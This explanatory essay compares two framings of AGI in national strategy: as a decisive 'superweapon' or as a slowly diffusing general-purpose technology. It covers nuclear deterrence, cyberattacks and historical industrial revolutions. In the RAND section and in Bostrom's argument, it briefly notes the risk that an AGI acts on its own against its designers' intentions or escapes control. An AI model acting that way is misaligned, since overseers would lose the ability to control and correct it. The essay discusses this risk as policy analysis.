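# Is AGI a superweapon or a general-purpose technology? Two framings in national strategy

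## What do the two framings claim, and which terms do they rest on?

Strategists tend to compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to either the atomic bomb or electricity. Those who compare it to the bomb take the superweapon framing. They believe the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive, weapon-like advantage over all others. Those who compare it to electricity take the general-purpose technology framing and expect AI's strategic effect to come from wide adoption over time. The two framings support opposing policies on secrecy, selling advanced chips abroad, state control of AI companies and relations between rivals, above all the United States and China. Both comparisons come easily to people who study international security, though Dumbacher (2025), in *The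 Path of Most Resistance*, thinks nuclear weapons are the most prominent comparison.

The difference is easiest to see in how each side would interpret the same event. Suppose a leading Chinese company announces AGI. Mitre (2025), who directs work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a policy research institute, described a similar case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. In his example, a company says its next model can produce the equivalent of a million computer programmers as capable as the top 1% of human ones. An official in Washington who holds the superweapon view would treat the Chinese announcement as an emergency, because a million such programmers could search American networks for weaknesses all at once. They could also work on the next model, widening the gap every month. The official would want to quickly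 match, steal or disable the Chinese system.

A colleague who holds the general-purpose technology view would instead ask what it costs to run a million artificial programmers, which Chinese firms and military units have the data, staff and procedures to use them, and how soon American firms could buy something similar. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this view some support. It argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because the state would still have to apply the system to valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. Sometimes that conversion might not work at all.

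The American company OpenAI has already come close to making such an announcement. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra and, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), said that the model marked the beginning of the "AGI era". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), a commentary by a writer on education, points out that this was a historical judgement, not a report of a test that Astra had passed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might one day look back on the model as the start of an era. In the scenario that opens *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, OpenAI instead announces preliminary AGI in late 2026 and supplies clear scientific evidence. CNAS allows for the possibility that AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. A government whose whole plan was to reach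 AGI first would then have trouble telling whether anyone had reached it.

### AGI and superintelligence

Part of the trouble is that AGI is defined in different ways. CNAS defines it as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* sets a higher bar, the ability to replace human cognitive labour. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss an even stricter definition, a single system able to perform all economically valuable tasks. They expect that target to keep receding, since people take up new work as machines take over the old. These thresholds are far apart, because a system could match people on most tests and still replace few workers if it makes serious mistakes or if no firm has reorganised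 its work around it.

The superweapon framing rests more on superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, than on AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing, focuses on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

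The idea of an intelligence explosion links AGI to superintelligence. It describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. If the loop runs fast, the first state to reach AGI soon reaches superintelligence too. If it runs slowly, a state might have AGI for years without gaining much military advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fast version, and they also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

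Whatever we call them, the AI systems of late 2026 do much more than chat. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) within ten days of November. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later it was certified by the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, software with which mathematicians check proofs step by step, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet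 fully understands the argument. OpenAI limited its model GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Progress is uneven, however. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi found OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than earlier models but in many ways less useful.

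### Decisive strategic advantage

The usual term for the lead a state would need is decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the AI debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One reader, commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's session on the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

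The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is very high and changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction. A state that can destroy its rivals but cannot stop them from destroying it in return does not have a decisive advantage.

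The reading group's favourite example was the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men with better technology brought down empires of millions. Other readers objected that disease killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish side. The same objection applies to AI. The effect of a state's lead in models would also depend on its allies, its industry and its enemies' weaknesses, so it is hard to predict how much the models alone would contribute.

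Today the main obstacle to domination is the nuclear arsenals of the other great powers. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this would take a very large lead, gained quickly, that produced new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions. It gives reasons to doubt that anyone could gain such a lead, one being that companies' current cybersecurity cannot prevent states from stealing their models.

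*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the opposing belief as the "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, a small lead is enough, because whoever first automates AI research can widen that lead until nobody can catch up. So the two sides can agree on the definition and still disagree about whether automated research would widen a lead faster than theft and imitation would narrow it.

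### What makes a weapon a superweapon

A superweapon, in the sense used here, decides a conflict, whereas an ordinary weapon only helps its owner win battles. Few states have one, and having it first is very valuable. AI might have some of these properties without the others.

On decisive effect, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI), distinguishes two tiers of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence in place, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a country's critical infrastructure. "Strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself, for example through sensors that reveal where a rival's missile submarines are, or defences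 that stop its missiles. Only a strategic monopoly meets the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because a state with subnuclear dominance might still have to bargain with any rival that kept a working nuclear deterrent.

A technology stays in few hands only if something needed to make it is hard to get. For the bomb that was uranium, and for AI Hendrycks and his co-authors point to compute. This is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, weaken this condition because nobody can recall a published file. The pattern in late 2026 is mixed. None of the eight models on TecAdmin's November list is available for download, but PYMNTS reports that the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper one.

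Being first is an advantage only if rivals cannot respond in time. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that they often can. AGI would probably give its developer military advantages, but armies adapt because war is so competitive, and even a perfect intelligence would have limited opportunities for easy strategic victories. This argument is weaker for a single surprise attack that leaves no time to adapt, which is why so much of the superweapon debate focuses on cyberweapons.

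### General-purpose technologies and diffusion

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard criteria for a general-purpose technology in 1995. People use it in many sectors, it keeps improving long after its introduction, and it leads to complementary innovation, meaning that its users invent new products and ways of working that build on it, which makes further improvements to the technology worth paying for.

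Atomic bombs have improved a great deal since 1945, but they fail the tests of widespread use and complementary innovation. AI easily passes the test of widespread use, with applications from finance to healthcare to defence, and the pace of new releases is evidence of continuing improvement. Complementary innovation is harder to judge because it happens inside thousands of separate organisations, but it matters most for strategy. A government that buys or steals a model does not also get the reorganised factories, trained staff and changed habits that make it productive.

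Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, sectors and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as the last of four stages. Invention develops new AI methods, such as large language models; innovation turns those methods into products; adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product; and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity, whose benefits came only after factory owners redesigned their plants.

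Adoption and diffusion are easy to confuse. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but they still show why the number of users is a poor measure of AI's economic or military importance.

### The rival claims

People who hold the two framings disagree on four points that matter to a government.

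| | Superweapon framing | General-purpose technology framing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the advantage arises | In the laboratory, once a system crosses some threshold of capability | In firms, public services and armed forces, as they reorganise around the technology |
| How long a lead lasts | Indefinitely, if the leader uses it to pull further ahead | Briefly for the best model, which rivals can buy, copy or steal; much longer for a lead in using AI well |
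| Who benefits | The first state to get there, and those it chooses to favour | Whoever adopts widely, including countries that never built a frontier model |
| What failure looks like | A rival arrives first, or states fight to prevent it | Excellent models, slow adoption, and gains that reach few people |

These are the plain versions. Actual authors mix them, and few would sign every cell in a column.

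### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor say their slogan, "AI is normal technology", is a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. The superweapon framing can be divided the same way. It is weak as a description of AI in late 2026, since no state has used a model to dominate its rivals. But its defenders mostly offer it as a prediction, so today's adoption figures do not refute it. Similarly, a spectacular new capability does not refute someone who predicts slow diffusion, because that person expects capabilities to arrive well before their effects.

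Even a firm belief that AGI would be a superweapon leaves open whether to race for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The Manhattan Trap* quotes, expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and those who argue for a race from that premise say that the United States must build it first. Hendrycks and his co-authors share much of the prediction, but their main proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They also recommend nonproliferation, a policy of keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from the same assumption about military advantage and concludes that a race would be self-defeating.

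People also borrow nuclear language without making any of these claims about AI itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose one. Hatz accepts this difference but finds that many of the works do not depend on a close similarity between the two. They use the nuclear case as a source of strategic vocabulary, warnings about failed policies, and justification for discussing ambitious proposals.

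AI could be both a superweapon and a general-purpose technology. Mitre told the senators that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", and also that it might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it at scale. Hendrycks and his co-authors find the comparison with electricity inadequate, but write that successful adoption of AI will help to determine national strength. Advice conflicts on which set of features should dominate a government's strategy. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts the American debate into sprinters, who expect AGI soon, marathoners, who expect selective diffusion sector by sector, and sceptics, who see another dot-com bubble. He wants near-term US strategy to align with one of the three, whereas CNAS would rather have Washington balance its near-term and long-term bets.

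## What is the argument that AGI would be a decisive weapon?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* set out the basic form of the argument in 2014. He asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that nobody could stop it, and argued that the answer depended largely on how quickly a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took decades, competitors would have time to copy the leader, but if it took days, a project with a few months' head start would finish before the next one began. The project might belong to a company or a government, and Bostrom worried more about whether anyone could control the machine than about which country owned it.

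Ten years later, Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries. His prediction of a decisive military advantage comes from *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which describes a race between the United States and China. Later writers have tried to make the claim more precise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models it using game theory. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, works out what a state with an AI lead would have to build to disarm a nuclear power.

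The argument needs five claims to be true:

1. AI automates AI research.
2. Automated research turns a short lead into a large gap in capability.
3. The leader turns that gap into military technology its rivals cannot match.
4. The new technology defeats the rivals' forces, including their nuclear weapons.
5. The leader can then stop anyone from catching up.

Each claim builds on the ones before it, although a state might need much less new weaponry if hacking alone could do the job.

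### From automated research to a large gap

Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms probably account for at least half of AI progress. Software could design algorithms, so a company with one automated researcher could run many copies of it. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Zweibelson imagines a system that can write a good doctoral dissertation in a month. A thousand copies would write a thousand in the same month and use the findings to improve the system. He borrows Aschenbrenner's comparison with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which took seven years and produced a far more destructive weapon.

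The evidence for this claim is strongest in software, where AI assistance is already mature. But AI research also needs experiments, and a thousand artificial researchers would have to share the scarce chips that run them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe in OpenAI's *AI and International Security* that the first developers to reach important thresholds have been those that invested enormous computing resources. If chips remain the limit, research will speed up by much less than the number of researchers grows.

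Whether a short lead grows into a large gap depends on how smoothly capability improves. Pruet and colleagues describe one case in which AI improves gradually as developers spend more, so a state that is a few months behind has slightly worse AI. In another case capability jumps, and those few months matter a great deal. Their example of a jump is planning. Some military moves, such as reorganising supply lines, look attractive at first but turn out badly several decisions later. If one side's AI looks six decisions ahead and the harm appears only at the eighth, that side makes the bad move. An enemy who can look ten decisions ahead can set such traps on purpose. A modest difference in foresight would then have a large effect, but only when the harm lies beyond what one side can foresee and within what the other can.

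Theft is a more immediate problem for the claim. Aschenbrenner thinks China might even steal the automated researcher itself, start its own intelligence explosion and, if it were less careful about safety, overtake the United States. So his argument works for the leader only if the leader can keep its models secret.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and Iraqi forces had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. He puts the coalition's losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms, which he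 thinks amounted to a lead of 20 to 30 years.

He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would equal the 20 to 30 years that the coalition had in the Gulf. A six-month lead would equal only about five years of progress, far less than the coalition's lead. For leads that short, Aschenbrenner relies on what the first superintelligences could do on their own, mainly through hacking.

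The comparison leaves out the work of turning designs into usable weapons. The coalition already owned its better weapons and had trained with them, whereas a state that is two years ahead in AI may have only better designs. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) wrote for RAND and Perry World House. If AGI had a brilliant idea for drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories and settle a thousand small matters of production and policy, and the armed forces would then have to make thousands more decisions before they could use the swarms. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that it was like putting a feast in front of someone who cannot open his jaw. Aschenbrenner admits there are frictions but thinks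 a billion superintelligent scientists would get a long way despite them.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could destroy its army without risking a nuclear attack on American cities. Even then, the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways AI might take this ability away. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications leaders use to order a launch, or build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back.

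How sure would an attacker have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the nuclear standoff. A first strike is worth trying only if the value of winning exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of making the attempt. Leave I aside for simplicity. At a 50% chance of success, winning has to be worth as much as the attacker would lose in a nuclear war. At 90% it has to be worth a ninth as much, and at 99% about a hundredth. An attacker therefore needs a π very close to 1, because D could mean tens of millions of dead.

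The same paper argues that no such restraint exists in the race to AGI, because the loser would have no second strike to threaten. This assumes that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, which is the point in dispute. If the loser's nuclear-armed submarines survived, the leader in AI would still risk retaliation, as any other nuclear attacker would.

Submarines are the hardest targets. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale would add satellites whose pulses of light can reach submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow the ones they find.

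Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Searching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and rivals could sabotage the sensors in their own waters or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment, since each might carry as many as 200 warheads. With an independent 95% chance of tracking each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60% chance of tracking all ten. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But Winter-Levy does not rule out temporary periods of vulnerability. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean.

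Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. Pimpale thinks that the radar satellites he proposes for finding submarines would find the trucks too, and that a truck is easy to destroy once located. Fearon answers that a defender can add decoys, probably with AI's help, to give an attacker more things to find. He draws on the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining so many uncertain sensor readings may be impossible for any computer, however intelligent its software.

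Silos are easy to find because they never move. Pimpale thinks missiles could become accurate to within a few metres, which would let an attacker destroy silos with small warheads, killing tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Many nuclear powers protect their silo-based missiles by planning to launch them as soon as sensors detect an attack, before the first warhead lands. An attacker would therefore have to shorten the warning time, for example with submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory, which Pimpale says could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

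An attacker that missed a few weapons would need missile defences. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel, when the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would still have caused three nuclear explosions.

Pimpale argues that AI could improve defences by making them cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, an attacker can afford to build enough of them to absorb the retaliation. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his own figures support a smaller saving. At the two American rocket companies he looks at, research and administration, which AI could most easily take over, account for roughly half to 70% of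 spending. Cutting all of that would make their products two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because parts like satellite star trackers cost far more to design and test than to make.

Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, partly because it worries about American missile defence.

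*Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could very quickly knock out the systems through which leaders order a nuclear launch. Fearon replies that nuclear powers already keep much of this equipment off outside networks and could do so more strictly. They could also program their missiles before launch, so that there would be no later signal to hijack. The weapons themselves may contain little to hack. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the first atomic bombs contained no computing equipment. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike could also automate its retaliation, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automating retaliation would preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

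Aschenbrenner also suggests that superintelligence might discover an entirely new way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely. No one can disprove this. Fearon objects that if writers are free to imagine any power that physics allows, they can always invent a threat that no policy could meet.

A leader would also have to trust the estimate of π without being able to rehearse a disarming strike. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon does not see how AGI could give a reliable probability for an untried operation that depends on thousands of uncertain steps.

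### Would the lead last long enough?

Most of the equipment that such a strike needs does not exist yet. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028, and Pimpale expects all the projects to become practical around the mid-2030s. Fearon thinks there will almost always be a delay between an AI's idea and a working weapon, because engineers have to design it, factories have to make it and people have to practise with it. If the lead in AI lasts months, it will end long before the satellites and interceptors are ready.

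The delay hurts defenders too. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster. By 2040 the science of finding submarines would have advanced by a century, before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states take so long to modify strategic systems that they might not keep up with newly discovered weaknesses. It still argues that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, though this would mean an arms race. Defenders can also take some measures quickly, without a new generation of submarines, such as adding decoys, raising alert levels or moving submarines into protected waters. Lalwani allows that a very fast intelligence explosion could change this.

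People who think the lead could still be decisive usually point to hacking, which needs very little new hardware. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces before the systems were more widely used. Pimpale takes the software flaws that Anthropic's model Mythos has found as a sign of what is coming. He thinks AI is unlikely to hack launch-warning systems outright, but expects it to confuse or delay them.

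Fearon thinks cyberattacks could matter in a conventional war. If one side could find every flaw in its own systems that the enemy was exploiting, and at the same time disable the enemy's communications and targeting, it could gain a large short-term advantage. He does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides had strong cyber capabilities, neither could be sure that its weapons would work, which might make both more cautious about starting a war.

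He thinks the effects of a cyberattack on a nuclear power would be temporary. The target would repair its networks, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly with physical strikes or overthrow the government, which would require hardware. The argument therefore fits a short lead best in the case of a surprise cyberattack during a conventional war, such as one over Taiwan. That attack could decide the battle and change who controls the island, but it would give the attacker subnuclear dominance at most.

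### Could the winner stop others catching up?

A state that got far ahead would still have to keep everyone else from building AGI. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to use its lead as the United States used nuclear technology, when it helped other countries with peaceful uses in return for their agreement not to build bombs. This might work with countries that have no nuclear weapons and want access to AI.

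It is much less likely to work against rivals that can threaten nuclear war. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet American superiority in warheads has not stopped its nuclear programme. Winter-Levy makes the same point about Russia, whose economy is about one-fifteenth the size of America's. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts since then to an auction, in which the side willing to run a higher risk of nuclear war can outbid a stronger one. A state facing permanent subordination would accept a very high risk.

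In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says the leader would also have to disable all its rivals' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage, so disarming China but not Russia would not be enough. Its rivals might also attack first. Pruet and colleagues describe two states, one of them permanently behind in AI. The state that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but much more if it expects the leader to gain a sudden, decisive advantage. MAIM builds on this incentive.

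### Wonder weapons among RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd, lists decisive weapons, which it calls "wonder weapons," as the first of five dangers that governments have to plan for. Mitre's example for the Senate was a smaller claim than Aschenbrenner's: a cyber capability so good that one strike would leave the enemy completely unable to strike back in cyberspace.

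AGI might also help non-experts make dangerous weapons, or act on its own against its designers' intentions. The race for AGI could cause a conflict nobody wanted, even if no state ever built a wonder weapon, because governments respond to what they believe their rivals can do. Mitre has also warned that progress on one problem can make others worse, according to a summary of his June 2025 talk. For example, a crash programme to build the wonder weapon first would probably increase the risk of conflict.

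Fearon ranks the same problems differently. He does not think wonder weapons are likely enough to justify an intense arms race or a pre-emptive attack, and he would put more effort into keeping weapons of mass destruction away from individuals and small groups. He is equally doubtful about Mitre's remaining problem, a shift in the balance of power through military adoption, which could favour forces that hide over forces that search, for example, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre includes this problem because he finds that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first.

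## Why might spreading AI through an economy matter more than building it first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied the economic side of Mitre's point that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding asks why some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions. He concludes that the winners put a general-purpose technology to use across their whole economy, and that they often had not invented it. If the same is true of AI, a government could win the race to AGI and still fall behind a rival that used AI better.

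### Leading sectors or wide adoption

The standard explanation is leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating invention in new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. Ding (2021) had already tried to replace this theory in his doctoral thesis. The usual examples are German chemicals in the late 19th century and Japanese electronics in the 1980s. The profits come early, while few others can make the product, and go mainly to a handful of industries. A government that believes this will fund cutting-edge research, train the best scientists and try to stop its discoveries from leaking abroad.

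Ding disagrees about the timing, because he thinks a general-purpose technology needs decades of adaptation before it raises productivity much. He thinks one country can hardly keep every important invention in electricity or computing to itself, so the lasting advantage goes to whoever uses the inventions most widely. He expects the gains to come from improvements in almost every sector rather than spectacular growth in two or three. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he illustrates this with electric vehicles. AI can help firms predict when the vehicles will need repairs and how much power they will draw from the grid, but better electric vehicles do not transform AI. He therefore doubts that China's lead in them will change its long-run economic position.

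Ding attributes faster adoption in some countries mainly to "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, courses and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt a technology to a shipyard or an insurance office. These engineers fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty and carry information between the people who develop the technology and the firms that use it.

### Three industrial revolutions

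British cotton was the obvious leading sector in the first Industrial Revolution, and its output soared after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. But textiles account for only a small part of the later growth in British productivity, industrial output and income per head, as Wellisz (2024) notes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book. Ding credits machinery and the factory system, which spread through many industries. Night lectures at mechanics' institutes trained some of the people who spread them. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, also mention trade associations, which supported many mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

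Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain, while Germany produced many of the most celebrated breakthroughs in chemistry. Ding points out that American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with America's rise. He thinks the American advantage lay in machine tools, which let factories produce interchangeable parts. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding writes that American firms adapted these tools to almost every branch of industry, which helped the country sustain faster growth than Britain or Germany. The Americans were also better at scaling up basic chemical processes across many industries. Germany had a strong system of scientific education, but Ding argues that a country needed to train a great many engineers as well as a few outstanding scientists.

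Japan is the hardest case for leading-sector theory to explain. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and were strong in semiconductors, and prominent commentators warned that Japan would threaten American economic leadership. But its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding compares the industries that made information technology with those that used it heavily. Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in the first group but lagged far behind in the second. American universities had adjusted more quickly to the demand for computing skills, and their computer science programs trained people who could put computers to work in ordinary companies.

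David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan fell short for simpler reasons. It had far fewer people than the United States, and its governments put off economic reform for decades. Ding replies that Japan's challenge to the United States was serious. In the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. Kang is right that a lot went wrong in Japan, and one case cannot isolate slow computerisation as the cause. But a small population does not explain why the trouble appeared in the industries that used computers rather than those that made them.

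Three revolutions are a small sample, and Ding chose them knowing how they ended. He therefore also tests, across a broader sample of countries, whether those that train software engineers more widely take up computers more thoroughly, as he expects. Daniel Drezner counts the book's quantitative evidence in its favour, and Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen value the test because it shows whether the argument holds beyond the great powers. But most countries have never competed for economic leadership, so the broader sample can test only the link between training and adoption. The link between adoption and the rise of a great power still depends on the historical cases.

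### Why electricity took 50 years

Ding takes the idea of a long delay from economic historians, above all Paul David, who studied the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current. Ding and Dafoe (2021) summarise the history in *Engines of Power*. The dynamo dates from 1871, Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and the steam turbine generator followed in 1884. Yet electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

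Factories took time to benefit from electricity because they were designed around steam power. A 19th-century factory ran on one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing only the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could change the layout of the whole plant. This also required better machine tools and power from central utilities, and owners whose steam-driven plants still worked had little reason to hurry.

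Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics, and the effects became visible only in the 1990s. Even the industry that wanted a technology most could be slow to adopt it. Bell Labs developed semiconductors largely to improve telephone networks. Makers of hearing aids and computers were using them within a decade of the transistor's introduction, but the telephone industry took much longer.

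Ding expects AI to spread slowly too. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he told Wang (2025) that general-purpose technologies have taken several decades to affect productivity across an economy. He also thought it was too early to say how well China would adopt the models of companies such as DeepSeek.

### Do armed forces follow the same pattern?

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to "enabling" technologies such as the combustion engine or electricity. A report he co-wrote for CNAS (2018) contrasted these with a nuclear device or a battleship. Horowitz thought that if companies kept driving AI forward, and military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones, the technology might spread quickly to armed forces around the world. First movers would then struggle to keep their advantage, and the military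 gap between the United States and China could narrow. He added that this might not happen if the most important uses came from purely military research, or if the cost of computing excluded all but the richest countries. He was writing only about narrow AI, which does one constrained task, such as playing the board game Go, so his argument tells us little about AGI.

Ding and Dafoe accept the comparison with electricity but expect the leaders to stay ahead. They think that, besides dynamos, an army needs engineers, suppliers and infrastructure to electrify. Most of that support comes from the civilian economy, so countries with a strong electrical industry benefit most. Part of the benefit is indirect, because more productive factories can make more and better weapons.

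The early military uses of electricity were varied and often unglamorous. During the siege of Paris in the Franco-Prussian War, the French used searchlights to reveal Prussian troops at night. The forts in New York harbour got dynamos for searchlights in 1898. By 1914, about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from a central position with one electrical trigger. Each improvement was fairly small, but Ding and Dafoe think they were important in combination.

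Ding and Dafoe mainly compare Britain and Russia. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, during its war with Japan, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on this. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check whether Russia was simply bad at absorbing new military technology, Ding and Dafoe also examine how well it kept up with Britain in submarines, which arrived in the same period but had few non-military uses. This second comparison is imperfect because early submarines also depended on electricity, using batteries to run underwater.

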